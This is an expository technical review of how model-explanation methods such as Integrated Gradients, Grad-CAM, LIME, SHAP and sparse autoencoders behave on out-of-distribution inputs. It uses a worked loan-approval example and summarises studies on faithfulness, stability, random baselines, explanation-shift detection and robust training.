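# Explanation methods on out-of-distribution inputs, and what explanations cost to compute

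## How models are explained, and what counts as out of distribution

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and an input, and describes why the model gave its output. A deep neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Yet a lender may have to justify refusing a loan, and an engineer may suspect that a model gets the right answers for bad reasons. To be useful in practice, an explanation has to stay accurate when the data change, because most models eventually receive data unlike their training data. Explanations can also be expensive, because some methods need thousands of times as much computation as the prediction itself.

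Most of the methods below are local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, give loan approval as a case that calls for them. It is also a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a bank's model reads four columns about an applicant and returns an approval score, where 0 means refuse and 1 means approve. The model multiplies each column by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, 0.32. (All the figures are invented.)

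| Column | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, thousands a year | 60 | 40 | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| Debt, thousands | 20 | 15 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Years in current job | 18 | 8 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Age | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The average applicant scores 0.50 and this one scores 0.70. The last column, each weight times the distance from the average, adds up to the 0.20 difference. These values are an attribution, an explanation that scores every part of the input for its influence on the output. A model this simple needs no special method to produce one, but a neural network has no single weight for each input to read off, and methods differ in what they do instead.

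### The families of method

Gradient-based methods use the model's derivatives. The input gradient measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed by a tiny amount. Computing it requires one input and access to the model's internals, and the result is one number per column or pixel. For the loan model, the gradient is just the list of weights, so debt ranks first, whereas income has the largest contribution in the table. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity per thousand and the contribution measures how far the column has moved this applicant from the average.

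The gradient does have a blind spot. Say the bank changes the model so that income adds 0.02 per thousand up to 50 and nothing beyond. At an income of 60 the gradient for income is zero, though income has lifted the score by 0.20. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised this objection and proposed Integrated Gradients as the remedy. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image or the average applicant. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, collecting gradients of the model F on the way:

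IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Between incomes of 40 and 60, the gradient is 0.02 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so it averages 0.01. Multiplying this average by the distance of 20 recovers the missing 0.20. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) belongs to the same family but is for convolutional image models, which pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Given an image and a class such as "cat", Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every map in the last convolutional layer. It averages each gradient over all positions to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that counted towards "cat", with 14 by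 14 cells in the networks the paper mostly used.

Perturbation-based methods need no access to the inside of the model. They alter the input and watch the output. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input, each keeping some parts and changing others, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results by making this sum small:

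Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy of the input, z′ lists which parts of the input that copy kept, and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The explanation is a short list of words, image patches or columns with their weights in the stand-in model g. The stand-in only has to match f near this one input.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP methods on them. Imagine revealing the four columns to the model one at a time and crediting each with the change in the score at the moment it appears. The credit can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all the orders, 24 of them for four columns. In symbols, with N the set of d columns and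 v(S) the score when the model knows only the columns in S:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Computing v(S) is awkward because most models cannot run with columns missing. The method has to fill the gaps, commonly with values from other applicants. For a linear model with independent columns, the sum simplifies to the weight times the distance of the applicant's value from the average, which is shown in the last column of the table.

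Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two columns, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each column half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the second column all the credit when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

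Feature dictionaries work on the inside of a network. If the bank replaced its weighted sum with a small neural network, then somewhere between the columns and the score each applicant would become a vector of intermediate numbers, called an activation. Single entries in that vector seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder, the best-known kind of dictionary, learns a large set of directions such that a sum of just a few of them approximately rebuilds any given activation:

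h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … , with most of the a's equal to zero

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation and returns the few directions active in it, with their strengths. A person or another model must then work out what each direction represents (perhaps "heavy debt for this income") by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as sometimes difficult and adds that the learned dictionaries of directions can have gaps in unpredictable places.

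The newest family replaces the dictionary with a language model that describes activations in sentences. So far, the model being explained is also a language model, so these methods would apply to the bank only if it used one to read application letters. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer plain-English questions about activations it is given. They train it on questions whose answers they know, such as whether the original text was positive or which words came just before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not need known answers. They train one model to describe an activation h in words and another to rebuild h from the description alone, and reward the pair for a small reconstruction error. This objective does not require the description to be readable or true, but they keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries.

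The compute these methods need can be compared in model calls, where one call is one run of the explained model on one input. If missing columns are filled with their averages, brute-force Shapley values for the loan applicant take 16 calls, one for each subset of the four columns. If the method instead fills them with values from each of 100 past applicants and averages the results, every subset except the complete one needs 100 calls, for a total of 1,501. Sundararajan and colleagues put Integrated Gradients at 20 to 300 calls, though each includes a backward pass to get the gradient and so takes more compute than a plain prediction. Model calls do not capture the compute needed to train and run explainers that are themselves networks.

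### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. To illustrate the danger of confusing them, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation and always loses some information.

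Stability concerns neighbouring inputs: how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey give a usual formal version, which requires some finite constant L such that, for every pair of inputs,

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where φ is the list of attributions. Getting the same explanation twice for the same input is a separate property, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, call consistency. LIME can fall short of it simply because it draws its altered copies at random.

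An explanation can be faithful, plausible or stable without being either of the others. For example, suppose a program gives "age" as the sole reason for every loan decision, but the model gives age a weight of zero. The explanation is stable because it never changes, but it is unfaithful to the model, and no loan officer would find it plausible.

Suppose a program writes a letter to each applicant and picks the reason at random. It might give "a steady job" for one applicant and "modest debts" for another whose figures differ by a few pounds. Every letter is plausible, but the reasons have no connection with the arithmetic and change without cause.

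An explanation can be faithful without being stable or convincing if the model itself is unusual. Suppose a model uses only age when income is below 60 and only debt when income is above 60. For two applicants with incomes of 59.9 and 60.1, a correct explanation switches from age to debt, even if their scores are the same. The explanation is unstable because the model is, and a loan officer who reads that a decision depended on age alone will suspect a bug.

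Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar. If so, an explanation that changes between near-identical inputs with the same output must be unfaithful. This test is fair for a smooth model, but it would reject the correct explanation of the model with a jump at 60.

Human evaluation does not settle whether an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task with its help, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

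### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers therefore test attributions by removal. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, define two scores. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and r for the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

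If the marked parts drove the prediction, removing them should weaken it, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those parts should leave the prediction unchanged, so *low* sufficiency is good. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average both measures over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

The loan model always needs four numbers, so a column can't be deleted the way a word can be deleted from a sentence, and its value has to be replaced. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) write the second term as f(Replace(x, e)), where e marks which parts to keep and Replace fills in the rest. If the filler is the average applicant and the score is a probability of approval, marking income as the important column gives a comprehensiveness of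 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Marking age gives 0 and 0.20, which is worse on both measures. Marking debt gives a comprehensiveness of −0.10. Replacing the debt raises the probability of approval, as it should, because the debt was evidence against approval.

Income is perfectly sufficient here partly by luck. The model also used debt and years in the job, but their effects happen to cancel for this applicant, so setting both to average doesn't change the model's output.

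### Where unfamiliar data enter

A model learns from examples drawn from a population in which some things are common and others rare, called the training distribution. Hase and colleagues call an input out of distribution (OOD) when it does not come from that distribution. Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use differ, as a whole, from the data it was trained on. For example, the distribution shifts if a bank trains its model on salaried employees and then starts lending to the self-employed.

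An input can be unfamiliar even when each of its values is common. Many applicants are 22 and many have spent 18 years in their job, but no applicant fits both descriptions, and checking each column separately would miss the combination.

Unfamiliar data can enter an explanation in three places. The most obvious is the input being explained. If an applicant earns 900 thousand and is otherwise like the one in the table, the loan model returns a score of 9.1 on a scale meant to stop at 1. The model gets that number by extending a straight line, and nothing in its training supports it.

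An explanation method can also feed the model unusual altered inputs even when the applicant is ordinary. While computing a Shapley value, the method may keep the applicant's 18 years in the job and borrow an age of 22 from someone else, which produces a person who started work at four. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues guessed that such mixtures could distort attributions. Integrated Gradients runs an image model on a series of darkened pictures when the baseline is black. Hase and colleagues give a clearer case, in which a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words and the explanation method then hides the word behind a mask symbol that never occurred in training. The model's output for the symbol depends more on the model's design and random starting weights than on any data, and every attribution depends on that output. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM avoid this problem because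 they run the model only on the real input. The removal tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both need altered inputs, so they can go wrong in the same way as the explanations they check.

Finally, an input can be out of distribution for the explainer, if the explainer is itself a trained model. An amortised explainer, for example, is a network trained to predict attributions in a single pass. The bank might train one on its salaried customers and later retrain the loan model, but not the explainer, to include the self-employed. The new applicants would then be out of distribution only for the explainer. The same can happen with feature dictionaries and activation oracles, which are trained on a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on activations from a base model, then apply them to further-trained versions of it that were not in the oracles' training data.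 According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explainers that learn from known answers generally have narrow training data, because they can be trained only where researchers have some way of knowing the answers.

One self-employed applicant can run into all of these at once.

### A bad model or a bad explanation

For the applicant with an income of 900 thousand, the Shapley value of income is 0.01 × (900 − 40) = 8.6. This value looks absurd but is correct, because the model did add 8.6 for income. The explanation accurately shows a fault in the model, which handles badly an input it was never prepared for. An explanation that credited the score to a steady job would seem more plausible, but it would be false.

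Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a well-known image example of this. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. When the classifier mislabels a husky as a wolf, the heat map highlights the background instead of the animal. The heat map accurately shows the model's flaw, though a viewer might well conclude that the explanation method is broken.

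An explanation map alone does not show whether the model or the explanation is at fault. A map that highlights the background may be a faithful explanation of a bad model or a faulty explanation of a sound one. Even a map that highlights the animal can mislead, because the model may be detecting snow while the explanation method wrongly highlights the animal. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a faulty explanation can reduce trust in a model that works or, more seriously, increase trust in one that does not. The same caution applies to explanations in words. A natural language autoencoder may describe an activation as being about dogs when the text was a baking recipe. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls such a description "implausible" rather than "false", because it is possible, though unlikely, that the model was computing something about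 dogs.

The two faults need different repairs, either new training data for the model or a different explanation method. Telling them apart takes some independent knowledge of what the model computes. The loan model's weights are visible, so anyone can check the 8.6. For deep networks, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data.

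## Explanations of inputs that differ from the training data

A camera trap is a camera left in the wild to photograph passing animals. If a network is trained to identify animals in pictures from a few camera traps, pictures from a new one are out of distribution because the trees, light and ground differ, even though the animals are the same. Several studies have tested whether attributions become less faithful on such inputs, and their results depend heavily on how they measure faithfulness.

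### New places

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, used about 11,000 camera-trap photographs from four locations. They trained a network on three locations and tested it on the fourth, repeating this so that each location was held out once. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM and scored the heat maps with an insertion test, a gradual version of sufficiency. The test starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels bit by bit, beginning with those the heat map ranks highest. If the map is good, the class score rises early and the area under its curve, which Li and colleagues call fidelity, is large.

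The study compared three ways of training the network. Standard training minimises the average error over all the pictures. GroupDRO gives priority to the location with the largest error, and IRM favours patterns that predict equally well at every location.

| Training | Fidelity, familiar locations | Fidelity, new location | Fall | Accuracy, new location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.194 | 46.1% |
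| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 0.145 | 43.2% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.092 | 47.6% |

Fidelity fell in every case. Li and colleagues also conclude that GroupDRO and IRM, which are meant for unfamiliar data, give less robust explanations than standard training, but their own figures hardly support this. Both lost less fidelity than the standard model, and GroupDRO ended with slightly higher fidelity. IRM had the best accuracy of the three at new locations but the worst fidelity, so better accuracy does not always mean better fidelity.

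Their second test used land-use data. The model takes nine attributes of a patch of land, such as its terrain and population, and predicts how much of it was built up in 2010. Li and colleagues held out one world region at a time and explained the predictions with the input gradient. They scored the explanations by "scientific consistency", the cosine similarity between the model's feature importances and those of models that experts had checked. The score ranges from −1, when the two sets of importances point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way. The average fell from 0.535 on familiar regions to −0.113 on new ones.

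That average includes strongly positive scores for Oceania (0.855) and Africa (0.810) and strongly negative scores for Russia (−0.856) and South America (−0.837). Yet the model's prediction error was smallest in Russia, perhaps because much of the land there is empty and easy to predict.

### The model's share of the blame

Scientific consistency compares an explanation with what experts expect, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The input gradient is the model's exact derivative, so if in Russia it points the opposite way from accepted science, the model has probably learned something odd and the explanation correctly shows it.

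The fall in Grad-CAM's fidelity is harder to divide between the model's reliance on the background and errors in the heat maps. At a new location, the standard model identified fewer than half of the animals correctly. If it was relying on branches and undergrowth all over the picture, a correct heat map would be large and diffuse. The test would then have to restore most of the picture before the class score recovered, so fidelity would be low even though the map was correct. Fidelity would also be low if the model was relying on the animal and Grad-CAM was highlighting the wrong place. Li and colleagues show heat maps that highlight tree branches even when the model identifies the animal correctly, but either cause could produce such maps.

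The half-blurred photographs in this test are also unlike the training data, which weakens the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a faithfulness test as valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the test uses.

Li and colleagues' tables don't include scores for random heat maps, which would be a useful baseline. If random maps also score 0.19 lower at new locations, then the shift has made the whole test harder and Grad-CAM has not got worse relative to chance.

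### What random explanations score

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, included a random baseline, which changed what their results meant. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, to judge the sentiment of reviews, then tested it on reviews from other sources without further training. Three of their datasets were film reviews from SST, film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, and the other three were Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own test set and two unfamiliar ones, which gives twelve shifts in all.

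For every prediction, they ranked the words with five attribution methods and also at random. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency at four cut-offs, from the top 2% of words to the top 50%. They rescaled both measures against the model's response to an empty input, and reversed sufficiency so that a higher score is better on both.

They expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases they rose. The results for the model trained on Yelp show why. The figures below are for DeepLift, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the words.

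| Test reviews | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Random | Margin | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23 as the reviews became less familiar, but the scores of random rankings rose by just as much, so DeepLift's margin over chance stayed at 0.04. The rise is therefore not evidence that DeepLift became more faithful. Scores probably rose because the model's predictions are less secure on unfamiliar text, so deleting almost any words changes them.

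Sufficiency scores can mislead in both directions. On SST, DeepLift's score rose from 0.29 to 0.44, but its margin over a random baseline halved. On IMDB, the score fell to 0.25, but the margin grew slightly.

The pattern holds beyond Yelp. The comprehensiveness of random rankings rose in ten of the twelve shifts. DeepLift's rose in eight, but its margin over random rose in only three. In those three, it was no better than random on the new reviews. When the model was trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry goods, random rankings scored 0.27, plain attention weights 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25.

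Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking of the same data, and trusting it more the larger the margin. This check takes little computation, since a random ranking needs almost none and the removal test is the same. It also means that raw faithfulness scores from different datasets should not be compared directly, as most before-and-after comparisons do.

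Even with the correction, attributions do not always get worse on unfamiliar reviews. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, beat random rankings and every other method on all the test sets. Its margin in comprehensiveness rose in six of the twelve shifts, fell in five and stayed the same in one, whereas DeepLift's fell in seven.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, also found large drops in explanation quality on images. They studied methods that explain a prediction by choosing a small set of image regions, and paired each familiar dataset with a related unfamiliar one, such as two collections of bird photographs. The chosen regions covered the eye, beak and head markings of familiar birds, but were fragmented and included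 background when the birds were unfamiliar. Scores worsened by up to 40% on insertion tests and on deletion tests that remove the top regions first.

Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of the model's own confidence to choose regions, since that confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar images. Their method estimates epistemic uncertainty instead. It adds random noise to the network's weights several times, with more noise for inputs further from the training data, and each time records how strongly the output responds to changes inside the network. Regions that leave the model uncertain then count for less. They report better scores on both familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining, though the extra runs increase the computation needed for each explanation. The 40% figure is a worst case, and as with the camera traps, a fall in an insertion score can reflect the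 model's errors as well as flaws in the explanation.

The camera-trap study used a convolutional network, but most image models now are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds. It varied the network rather than the data, so it does not directly test distribution shift. The ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. Grad-CAM and related methods were fairly unstable on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. One popular measure, faithfulness correlation, hardly separated good methods from bad ones. A 2023 finding about Grad-CAM on a convolutional network may therefore not apply to a current image model.

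Researchers have also begun to test whether a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is faithful. *SIFT* (2026) examines detectors of unfaithful reasoning and scores them by the chance that they rank an unfaithful case above a faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors averaged 0.76 on the model they were trained on and 0.58 on other models. Training on three or four models at once raised the average on other models to 0.65.

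One of the detectors in the same work relies on attribution, and its results seemed to change a good deal when the data shifted. But repeated runs with different random seeds and no shift showed that random sampling accounted for over 80% of the apparent change. This is another form of the random-baseline problem, since one has to know how much an explanation changes without a shift before blaming the shift for a change.

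### When an explanation ought to change

Some changes in explanations reflect differences between models rather than noise or errors. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example of an instrument review that reads "Work great and sound good". Models trained on reviews of instruments or digital music gave most weight to "sound good". The model trained on reviews of pantry goods gave most weight to "Work great", presumably because reviews of pasta sauce rarely mention sound. Each explanation may well be right for its own model.

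Stability tests penalise an attribution method for giving similar inputs different explanations, even when the model itself treats those inputs differently. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that two inputs that look alike to a person may be quite different to the model. They added faint random noise to an image, and the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With slightly more noise, still hard to see, it misclassified 85%. If the model is now responding to something else in the picture, a faithful explanation has to change too, and a test that penalises the change is measuring the model's fragility.

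They propose counting an input x̃ as similar to x only if the model treats it similarly as well:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ  and  ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

Here F_y is the model's raw score for the class it predicted, and δ and ρ are small limits. An attribution method is robust if its explanations for such inputs are close to each other on average. Kiourti and colleagues find the inputs by training a small image generator for each picture, which takes from under a minute to about three minutes.

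They then tried the measure on pairs of networks, one well trained and one whose training they had stopped early. An older stability measure ranked the attribution methods differently on the two networks, so it partly measured the network. The new measure gave the same ranking on both, as a test of the explanation method alone should.

The new definition still rests on the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, so, like the old measures, it would penalise the correct explanation of the loan model that switches from age to debt at an income of 60. It does remove the case where the output has visibly changed.

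Sometimes the model changes because it is retrained. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained many copies of the same kind of model on different random samples of the training data. They then compared the attributions for inputs on which the copies agreed with those for inputs on which they disagreed strongly. They call the second group out of distribution, but those inputs come from the same dataset as the rest, so the label really means high epistemic uncertainty.

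On census data, Shapley values computed in three different ways had four to six times as much variance between copies for the uncertain inputs. The variance roughly doubled for Integrated Gradients and did not rise for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy versions of the input.

Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that people should not use existing attribution methods on inputs about which a model is uncertain, but their evidence is narrower than that. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between each column's attribution and the effect of hiding that column. The correlation was close to zero for both certain and uncertain inputs. For exact Shapley values, it was 0.00 in one group and −0.01 in the other. Because the correlation was near zero even on easy inputs, it can't show that uncertainty reduces faithfulness. Also, if two copies of a model disagree about an applicant,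 faithful explanations of the two copies should differ too.

The variance still matters to the applicant. A bank might truthfully tell someone that it rejected their application because of their debt, when retraining the same model on a slightly different sample would have produced a different reason. The explanation is faithful to the model but is poor advice about what to change. Shaikhina and colleagues suggest reporting the spread of each attribution across retrained copies of the model. They also prove that if the bank averages the copies' predictions, the Shapley values of the averaged model are the average of the copies' Shapley values, so the same calculation gives both the explanation and its spread.

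### Detecting a shift from explanations

If explanations change on unfamiliar data, they might help detect it, but inspecting them one by one doesn't seem to work. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed attributions for small pictures of clothing, first with a model trained on clothing and then with models trained for other tasks, including one trained on handwritten digits and one trained to tell birds from dogs.

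The heat maps often looked alike. For the plain gradient, the clothing model and the digit model produced maps with a visual similarity of 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the correlation between the maps' pixel rankings was 0.001, which is essentially no agreement. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.69 and −0.003. A few methods kept some agreement in ranking, with guided backpropagation the highest at 0.51. But Adebayo and colleagues also found that resetting a network's upper layers to random values barely changes the maps this method produces.

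Part of the similarity comes from the image itself. Some methods multiply the gradient by each pixel's value, which gives zero on a black background regardless of the model. The garment's outline then appears in every map, and a viewer takes this to mean that the model has recognised the garment.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell. When the dogs belonged to breeds that the model had never learned, the testers rejected it because the labels were wrong, not because of the maps. Most people can tell when a dog's breed is badly mislabeled. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely on the explanations more in a field they know nothing about, which is also where a misleading map would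 do the most harm.

Comparing thousands of explanations by computer is more promising. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as the statistical distance between two sets of attributions from the same model:

d( φ(f, X_old), φ(f, X_new) )

where φ(f, X) is the table of Shapley values that explains model f on dataset X. To detect a shift, they compute Shapley values for some held-out familiar data and for the new data, mix the two, and train a simple classifier to tell which is which. If it does no better than guessing, the model is using its inputs in the same way as before. If it succeeds, its weights show which columns have changed their role. None of this needs to know the right answers for the new data, which a bank might not have until its loans come due.

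The obvious alternatives are to monitor the inputs or the predictions, and the loan model shows how each can fail. If the bank's applicants become older, an alarm on the inputs goes off, even though age has a weight of zero and so the decisions and the Shapley values don't change.

Suppose instead that each applicant earns 10 thousand less than before and owes 5 thousand less. The first change lowers every score by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.10, so the scores stay the same. But the contributions of income and debt have both changed, which sets off an alarm on the Shapley values. Predictions can't change while all the Shapley values stay the same, because the values add up to the prediction minus a fixed average.

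Mougan and colleagues also tested a shift that affects only how columns combine. They trained a model to predict the product of two unrelated columns, then supplied new data in which the columns had a correlation of 0.2. Each column on its own had the same distribution as before, and standard tests on 50,000 samples found no difference. The same tests on the Shapley values detected the shift, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, because the model multiplies the columns and each column's Shapley value therefore depends on both. In a purely additive model like the bank's, each column's Shapley values would keep the same distribution, so checking them one column at a time would miss the shift.

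A more realistic test used US census records. A model was trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied to 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. By the detector's measure, the 2018 data from California was the most like the original data and the data from Puerto Rico the least, with citizenship status as the biggest difference.

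An explanation shift is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't detect when the same kinds of inputs start leading to different outcomes. For example, if the same sort of people apply for loans during a recession but more of them default, the input data, the model's scores and the Shapley values all stay the same while the predictions get worse. They tested the method only on tabular data and leave images and text as an open question.

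### Training a model for consistent explanations

Li and colleagues try to prevent the problem instead of detecting it. Their method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), trains a model so that its explanations stay consistent across the sources of its data. DRE mixes pictures because nobody has correct explanations to train towards, or matched photographs of, for example, the same coyote in the same pose at two locations.

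It takes two training pictures, x and x′, that show the same kind of animal at different locations, and blends them in random proportions τ and 1 − τ. It explains both originals, by Grad-CAM for instance, and blends their heat maps in the same proportions. Then it explains the blended picture. Training penalises the distance D between this explanation and the blended heat maps:

loss = prediction error + λ × D[ g(τx + (1−τ)x′), τg(x) + (1−τ)g(x′) ] + γ × ( ‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁ )

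Here g is the explanation, and λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term rewards compact explanations. Without it, a model could satisfy the consistency penalty by spreading its attributions evenly over every pixel, which wouldn't show which pixels matter.

Accuracy at new camera-trap locations rose from 46.1% with standard training to 53.0%. The gain was 14 points at one location and almost nothing at another. Fidelity at new locations rose from 0.584 to 0.644, which recovers a little under a third of what the standard model had lost. On the land-use data, scientific consistency rose from −0.113 to 0.471, and the prediction error fell by 18.5%. Training took longer, at 33 minutes instead of 18 in the one comparison that Li and colleagues timed. Explaining a prediction afterwards takes the same amount of computation as before.

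DRE changes the model and leaves the explanation method alone. If Grad-CAM's maps improve because the network has stopped relying on branches, then the network probably caused a good part of the original fall in fidelity. Accuracy also rose, and in Li and colleagues' examples, explanations from two other methods, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, also moved from the background to the animal. Both results count against the possibility that the network merely learned to produce tidy Grad-CAM maps without changing what it relies on.

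The more serious objection is that an explanation can be consistent without being faithful. The program that gives "age" as the reason for every loan decision is perfectly consistent. One real example in Li and colleagues' own results is CGC, an earlier training method that encourages a model to keep its explanations the same when an image is cropped or flipped. CGC cut the inconsistency at new camera locations by more than 60% compared with standard training. But its fidelity there was 0.298, about half that of the standard model and the lowest of the six methods they compared.

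An ablation of DRE showed the same pattern. On a different set of photographs, a version trained with only the penalty for sprawling explanations had 64% lower inconsistency than the standard model, but fidelity dropped from 0.758 to 0.698 and accuracy from 74.6% to 71.2%. Anyone choosing between the two by the consistency of their explanations would have picked the less accurate model with the less faithful explanations.

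Kiourti and colleagues found a similar tension between robustness and fidelity in attribution methods. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by their measure but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less robust but more faithful. They ask whether this trade-off is general. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, makes almost any explanation more stable, but it can also remove detail that the model was using.

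In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain three small language models and measured stability as the average similarity between the explanations of texts with the same label. Replacing about a fifth of the words in film reviews with synonyms lowered BERT's stability score from 0.110 to 0.095. RoBERTa, a related model, was the most stable of the three, scoring 0.200 before the replacement. But it came last on a fidelity measure based on the five top-scored words, with 0.0025 compared to 0.0199 for BERT.

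The stability score can also penalize faithful explanations, because it compares every positive review with every other positive review, including pairs that share hardly any words. One critic may like a film for its jokes and another for its photography, and a method that gave both reviews the same attributions would be wrong about at least one of them.

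## Altered inputs that explanation methods create

The inputs in the camera-trap and review studies were unfamiliar because the data had changed. Many explanation methods create unfamiliar inputs themselves, so even the explanation of an ordinary input can depend on them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave a convolutional network, ResNet-50, a photograph of a flatworm with some small squares blacked out. Depending on which squares they hid, the network classified the photograph as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The black squares themselves may have contributed to the change, since they make the picture look a little like a crossword. But a method that works by hiding squares would treat each change of label as a sign that the hidden square showed something important about flatworms.

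They repeated this across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. As they blacked out more squares, the network increasingly answered with a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the answers had little connection to the part still visible.

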